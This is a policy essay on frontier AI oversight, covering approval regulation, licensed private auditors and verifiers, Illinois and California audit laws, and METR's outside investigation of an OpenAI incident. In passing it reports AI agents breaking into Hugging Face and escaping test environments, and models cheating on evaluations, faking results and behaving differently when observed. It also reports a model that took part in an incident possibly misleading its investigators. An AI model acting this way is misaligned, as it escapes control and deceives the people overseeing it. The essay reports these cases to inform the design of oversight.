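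In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) doubt that the drug approval model suits frontier AI. A frontier model is less clearly defined as a product than a pill because it is hard to separate from the tools and safeguards around it. Drug regulators usually know roughly which harms to look for, but nobody can put reliable probabilities on some of the harms from AI. The risks can also spread from one system or user to others, and many parties build, adapt and run a single system. Carpenter and Ezell leave approval regulation open as an option, but recommend learning from other kinds of AI regulation and improving the tests first.

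The events of 2026 strengthen the case for Salvador's first gate, which comes before the training run. A regulator that only approved releases would never have examined the OpenAI model behind the Hugging Face break-in, because the model was internal. At the first gate, a regulator could at least have asked how OpenAI would contain the model. It could not have known what the model would do, and it might have accepted the containment that OpenAI trusted at the time.

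The second gate looks weaker. Outside researchers found the flaw that led to the Fable 5 shutdown by attacking the safeguards after release. A regulator with enough time and skilled attackers might have found it, but thousands of users will always try more things than one team can. Specifying when a model is ready is also hard. The US government has had a threshold since at least August, but outsiders can't judge whether it is any good. Experiments can also be unreliable. The British institute found that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

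Carpenter and Ezell's worry about defining the product also proved justified. The Commerce Department first treated Fable 5 and Mythos 5 alike. Three weeks later, it let one return worldwide and restricted the other to approved American organisations. A regulator that approves "the model" would have to decide whether it was approving the weights, the safeguards or a list of permitted customers. Kimi K3 shows how risk spreads, because an American approval system would not have stopped a Chinese company from publishing weights for anyone to download.

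An approval system would also need far more capacity. If CAISSI spent its entire budget on testing 20 models a year, it would have $500,000 for each, with nothing left for standards, research or repeat tests. CAISSI also can't restrict the models it evaluates. The Commerce Department's export-control office can currently take a model offline, but evaluation isn't its main job. Congress could link evaluation to restriction without creating an FDA for AI, for example by requiring a published evaluation whenever the government restricts a model. Unlike a secret framework, this would also produce the experience that Carpenter and Ezell want regulators to learn from.

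Even in thorough tests, models may behave differently when they detect that they are under evaluation, so evaluators need evidence from real use to check their results. Most of that evidence is in developers' logs, which developers do not have to share when they give CAISI or the UK AI Security Institute a model to test.

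## Independent auditors and verifiers in Illinois and California

From January 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year and open their records to that auditor. California will designate qualified verifiers but won't require anyone to hire them. Private auditors could see logs that developers don't have to share with government testing centres, but they rely on money, access or both from the companies they judge.

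### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) makes the fullest argument for private verifiers. A first version appeared in their *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Clark works at Anthropic, one of the companies such a market would regulate.

Hadfield and Clark argue that legislatures and agencies are slow to turn a goal such as fair hiring into technical tests, and that industry standards bodies have the engineers but aren't accountable to voters for deciding what counts as fair. They therefore propose that a government set the outcome it wants and license several private regulators. Each company would have to buy the services of one regulator but could switch to another. The government would measure whether each regulator's clients achieve the outcome, and could suspend or revoke the licences of regulators that fail.

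For driverless cars, the outcome might be a maximum crash rate. One private regulator might analyse data from the cars to spot risky behaviour, while another might use track tests. Both would keep their licences only if their clients' cars stayed below the maximum, so they would compete on cost and convenience rather than on how much danger they tolerate.

Tests could then change faster than statutes. Suppose a law allows a chest X-ray model to miss at most 10 in 100 pneumonia cases and leaves the test to private regulators. If researchers discover that such models respond to a mark left by one brand of scanner, a private regulator can add images from that scanner to its test the following week. If the law had specified the test, the legislature would have to amend the law. Changing the limit would still take legislation, as Hadfield and Clark intend, because that choice is political.

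The approach could also help companies that sell in many countries. In one example, seven private regulators use different methods to check facial recognition software for fairness. One country licenses all seven, another rejects the seventh, and a third accepts only the last four. A company that hires the fourth regulator can sell in all three countries, although it may have to meet a different target in each.

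This depends on the government being able to measure the outcome, which it can do for common harms but hardly for catastrophes. Suppose models overseen by a careful private regulator cause a disaster once in 1,000 model-years, and those overseen by a lax one cause it once in 200. If each regulator oversees ten models for five years, the careful one has a 95% chance of a clean record and the lax one has a 78% chance, so the government would probably renew both licences.

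Hadfield and Clark do not use a numerical outcome in their own example of a catastrophic risk, help with biological weapons. Instead, an expert group would license testing companies that can give "high confidence" that a model does not help non-state actors make such weapons. The group would also decide what counts as high confidence, which is a judgement about methods. A more objective check would be to give each testing company models with planted flaws and count how many flaws it finds. Hadfield and Clark suggest something similar for drones, where officials would try to break into systems that a private regulator had approved.

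### Why a paid verifier may go easy

A company that can choose its own regulator will be tempted to choose a lenient one. Suppose a verifier has ten clients that each pay $1 million a year. If it fails one of them, that client moves to a rival and the verifier loses $1 million. If it passes a client that should have failed and the government finds out, it loses its licence and all $10 million. Leniency is therefore more profitable whenever the chance of discovery is below 10%. For a verifier with only two such clients, the threshold is 50%.

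The second case is closer to frontier AI, because few companies build frontier models. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that a market with two or three customers can hardly support several competing regulators. They suggest limits on market share and rules that make switching easier, but such rules also help companies leave a strict regulator. Their better answer is that rival regulators have a reason to expose one that cheats, and that a government can watch five or ten regulators more closely than 1,000 companies.

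They cite two failures of this kind of arrangement. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies had no formal government oversight, and the law protected them from liability for mistaken ratings. With the Boeing 737 MAX, the Federal Aviation Administration lacked the money to properly check the certification work it had delegated to Boeing. Private regulation saves a government some of the work of inspecting companies, but the government still needs experts, a budget and the will to revoke a licence.

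*Both eyes open* (2023) models such a market mathematically, with regulators competing for AI companies while a government sets the regulators' incentives. It assumes that the government can require every company that wants to deploy advanced AI to work with at least one regulator. Illinois has adopted a version of that requirement, but California has not.

### What an Illinois auditor examines

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require outside audits of frontier developers. The act covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but only developers with annual revenue above $500 million need an audit. These developers must also file a disclosure statement and pay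 a fee before they operate in the state. Illinois should have little trouble finding its handful of AI developers, whereas New York City has no list of the employers that need a hiring audit.

Each large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to define thresholds for catastrophic risk, explain how the company will reduce those risks, and cover models that only its own staff use. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists what the yearly audit report must contain:

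- whether the developer has substantially complied
- any material deviations, with the reasons for them and recommendations
- a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority
- the auditors' names, methods, sources and conflicts of interest
- the lead auditor's signature

The auditor may see all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but judges the company against its own framework. Suppose a framework allows the release of a model if experts judge fewer than 5 in 100 of its answers to be useful for making a biological weapon. If the company releases a model that scored 7 in 100, the auditor can report a breach. The auditor can't fail the company for setting the limit too high or using questions that were too easy. If the company had raised the limit to 10 before the release and published the change,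 a score of 7 would comply.

This kind of check is still worth having. For example, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI broke its own 30-minute limit for serious alerts when a model in training reached the internet in September 2026. An auditor with access to the logs could find out, if the limit was part of the framework.

A yearly audit can't catch such a breach while it is happening, so the state depends on incident reports for that. According to the law firm Cooley, developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has occurred, or within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of risks from internal use, normally every three months.

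A bad audit doesn't stop a developer from running its model. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a repeat. The $1 million maximum is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any developer that must be audited. Publicity may matter more, because the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

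The company redacts the report itself and may remove whatever it considers necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

Lawyers disagree about whether the state gets the full report. DLA Piper reads the law as giving the attorney general and the emergency management agency only the redacted version, and finds no explicit right for any state body to see the rest. Cooley writes that the developer must give both offices "the audit report", without mentioning redactions. If DLA Piper is right, the audited company decides which of the auditor's findings the state can read. Giving the attorney general an explicit right to see the full report would fix this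 and add almost no burden, since the company already has to keep it.

### Three state laws on disclosure

Apart from its audit requirement, the Illinois law closely resembles two earlier laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. All three require large developers to publish a safety framework and transparency reports, and to submit catastrophic risk assessments and critical safety incident reports to the state. DLA Piper notes that Illinois generally took the stricter version where the two earlier laws differed.

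| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Highest penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From January 2028 |

DLA Piper is the source for the dates and penalties. Cooley says the whole Illinois law takes effect in January 2028, but elsewhere gives that date only for the audits.

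An earlier version of SB 53 would also have required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year and send the results to the attorney general. California legislators removed that requirement, and they removed audits from bills on companion chatbots and on AI in health care. By July 2026, the state had not enacted any bill that required an independent audit of AI, according to the Assembly committee.

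The committee suggests that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may audit and by what standards. Business groups that opposed one of the bills described the AI auditing profession as "virtually non-existent". But few people will train as AI auditors if nobody has to hire one. Illinois is creating demand for auditors first and trusting that enough will appear, while California is starting with the auditors.

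### How California's bill lost its liability shield

Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 began in March 2025 as a much more ambitious plan, under which the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models and applications. If a certified system injured someone or damaged property, its developer would have had a complete defence in court, except in cases of intentional misconduct. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which draws heavily on Hadfield and Clark, proposed private bodies that would hold frontier developers to "an elevated standard of care". The bill would similarly have had certifiers check for "heightened care".

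The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives the case against the shield. A company could buy certified software for its driverless cars, notice serious safety problems and put the cars on the road anyway. If a car then killed a pedestrian, the family couldn't recover damages from either the company or the developer. The shield would also have given companies a reason not to look for problems in certified software, because their conduct couldn't be intentional if they didn't know about the problems. The committee also feared a "race to the bottom" in which certifiers lowered their standards to win clients.

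The effect on a developer depends on how good the certifier is. Suppose a careless developer can expect to pay $50 million a year to people its models injure. Extra care costs $20 million and reduces those payments to $10 million. Certification costs $2 million, and the certifier can't tell a careful developer from a careless one.

| Legal effect of certification | Payments if careless | Payments if careful | Saving from extra care |
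|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 million | $10 million | $40 million |
| Complete defence | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Presumption of care that cuts payments by 60% | $20 million | $4 million | $16 million |
| Evidence in court that cuts payments by 10% | $45 million | $9 million | $36 million |

Extra care is worth its $20 million only in the first and last rows. With a perfect certifier, the shield would work well, because a careful developer would spend $22 million on care and certification and pay no damages, while a careless one would fail certification and pay $50 million. The bill's supporters were in effect betting on good certifiers before any existed, and injured people would have borne the cost if those supporters were wrong.

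McNerney agreed in April 2025 to replace the defence with a presumption that a certified developer had taken due care, which an injured person could rebut. By June 2026 the bill had dropped the presumption too. That version would have set up a seven-member commission to write two levels of standards, one for complying with state law and one for going well beyond it. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people couldn't have the expertise to do this for health care, finance, transport and every other sector. The final bill dropped the commission and its standards.

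Under the final law, a developer's audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. This restores most of the incentive to take care, but gives developers little legal reason to hire a verifier. In the example, certification would cost a careful developer $2 million and save it $1 million in damages. A careless developer would save $5 million if it could fool the verifier, so weak verifiers would attract careless developers.

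Dropping the shield was sensible while nobody knows how good the verifiers will be. Developers may still want an assessment to reassure customers or investors. But those with something to hide can choose not to request one, much as some New York employers paid for hiring audits and then withheld the results.

### What SB 813 and AB 1405 require

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and a companion bill, AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency can designate some auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs). IVOs must have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and in choosing how to measure them.

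The law, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to publish the requirements for applicants and the procedures for suspending or ending a designation. Illinois's audit duty starts the same day, so the first Illinois auditors may well begin work before California has designated anyone.

An IVO must be free of the assessed company's control and must not depend on the company for operations or management. The company may pay it reasonable market rates, but the payment must not depend on the result. These rules do not stop a company that dislikes an honest report from hiring a different IVO the next year, so an IVO that wants repeat business still has a reason to be lenient.

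When deciding whether to withdraw a designation, the agency must consider failures to follow appropriate standards, false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence. The 2025 version also listed serious harm caused by a certified model and methods that new technology had made obsolete, but the final list omits both. The agency could perhaps treat either as evidence of incompetence, but an IVO whose certified model had caused serious harm would have a better argument for keeping its designation than under the 2025 version.

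Every IVO must report to the agency and the legislature each year on its standards, methods, governance and funding. It doesn't have to report what its assessments found, so the agency won't know how many companies each IVO passed or whether those companies later caused harm. Hadfield and Clark's model depends on that information, and the agency should ask for it when it writes the designation criteria.

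Developers can build, release and run models in California without hiring an IVO or undergoing an audit. If a company does hire an IVO, the law doesn't require it to fix the problems the IVO finds, and the IVO can't take a model out of use. The state licenses private verifiers, as Hadfield and Clark want, but it hasn't set outcomes for them to achieve and doesn't guarantee them customers.

The law requires the agency to review the criteria "regularly" and revise them as technology and best practice develop, with advice from working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The June version required a review at least once a year, which would have been harder to postpone.

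Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that she sees the laws as a first step towards a system with more required audits. OpenAI called California's laws a step in the right direction, but would prefer Congress to require independent assessments nationally.

### Virginia's study and the federal draft

In April 2026 Virginia's governor signed a law that requires the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to evaluate a framework for IVOs. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes the framework, reports that the bill passed by 84 votes to 14 in one chamber and 40 to 0 in the other. Fathom also sponsored SB 813. In 2025 the Senate Judiciary Committee noted that Fathom hoped to become a certifier and expected only a handful of organisations, including itself, to qualify. Fathom takes no money from AI companies, but it still had an interest in the rules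 for choosing certifiers.

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that two members of Congress released in June 2026, comes much closer to a regulatory market. A federal centre would license the IVOs. Every large frontier developer would have to hire one twice a year and give it unredacted records. The IVO would judge whether the developer's safety framework was adequate and whether the developer was following it. The centre would receive the results, refer suspected violations to the attorney general and discipline bad IVOs.

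On paper, this fixes the main weaknesses of both state laws, but the centre would probably be the government's small existing testing centre or something like it. If Congress gave it the new duties without more staff, it could end up like the Federal Aviation Administration before the 737 MAX crashes, with the authority to check the private inspectors but too few people to do it.

Anthropic has proposed funding evaluators through the government or a pool that several developers pay into, so that no evaluator depends on a single company. If an outside body also assigned evaluators to companies, an evaluator could be strict without risking the loss of a client. The proposal would also let evaluators publish their criticisms freely, except for confidential information.

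### METR's six days at OpenAI

The inquiry into OpenAI's Hugging Face incident shows how much an outside reviewer can depend on a company even when the company pays no fee. The nonprofit METR sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research. OpenAI invited them, though no law required it to. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms in unusual detail.

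| Question | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| Who paid the investigators? | METR took no payment from OpenAI |
| Who paid for the computing? | OpenAI, through free credits worth about $400,000 |
| Who set the scope? | OpenAI limited the dates and the questions |
| What could they see? | About 1,300 records of agents' work, and more data on request |
| What could they not use? | The main model involved, or direct access to OpenAI's systems |
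| Who could edit the report? | OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the outline of the terms |

The scope left out OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. A regulator would most want an outsider to judge these matters. OpenAI covered some of them in its own 37-page report, while the investigators' report ran to 91 pages, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and didn't check it.

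OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 records that it had selected. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and provided a much larger set, which led them to substantially expand and revise their conclusions. OpenAI deserves credit for its openness, but if it had refused, the published report would have relied on less than a quarter of the records, and METR could not have compelled it to provide the rest. The Illinois law gives auditors a right to the materials they reasonably need for a yearly compliance audit, but not for an inquiry into an incident.

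METR's work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and it worried that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders after future incidents. It says this concern affected some of its judgements about drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions. It also says that OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions except what the report points out. The report is unflattering to OpenAI, so the arrangement didn't produce a whitewash. Still, investigators who rely on companies for future invitations have much the same incentive to soften their findings as auditors who rely on them for fees.

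The $400,000 paid for OpenAI's own model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read the records, many of which were millions of tokens long. TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI was the subject of the investigation, funded it and supplied the tool. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident. The investigators found errors in its analysis and could not rule out that it had misled them. A model from another developer would have been more independent, though OpenAI might not have wanted to send its internal records to a competitor.

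The cost is modest for a large developer, at less than 0.1% of the revenue that brings a company under the Illinois audit duty, but it would soon become large for a nonprofit or public agency investigating many incidents. METR has documented 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. At $400,000 per incident, the computing alone would cost $17.6 million, more than the American testing centre's yearly budget. Most of those incidents were surely much simpler, so the actual cost would be lower, but whoever pays it will influence how many are investigated thoroughly.

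METR now wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with the ability to run the models involved and examine their training data. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the report's version on the forum LessWrong, wants legislation to force companies to accept such an investigation once an incident passes a set level of severity. The commenter also asks for editorial independence and the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board gets after a plane crash. Under such a law, investigators would not need a company's invitation, which would remove much of the pressure METR describes.

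### Which jobs a government can delegate

*Frimpong on Supervising Artificial Intelligence* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) reports Victor Frimpong's comparison of supervision in five established fields: Swiss rules against money laundering, American securities regulation, EU data protection, EU product assessment, and self-regulation in Indian securities markets. Frimpong concludes that delegating supervision to private bodies suits limited, technical tasks, and that public authorities should be directly involved where a task requires coercion or strong public accountability. Hybrid arrangements are useful where technical skill and legal authority must be combined. The study draws on documents about fields other than AI, so it can suggest a division of labour but can't show how well that division would work for frontier models.

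On this view, a private verifier could test whether a model helps people make biological weapons, but a public body should decide whether to take the model off the market. Neither Illinois nor California has assigned that decision to a public body, so the results of the private tests have no fixed consequence for the model.

Frimpong also concludes that delegation creates a need for "meta-supervision", in which public authorities oversee the competence, independence and performance of the private supervisors. California's agency can check competence and independence from the annual reports and applications, but performance is harder to judge from paperwork. New York's Comptroller checked the city's hiring audits more directly by re-examining a sample, and found potential violations that the city's agency had missed. Illinois will have so few audits each year that it could have a second auditor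 repeat one of them, chosen at random after the first auditor has signed.
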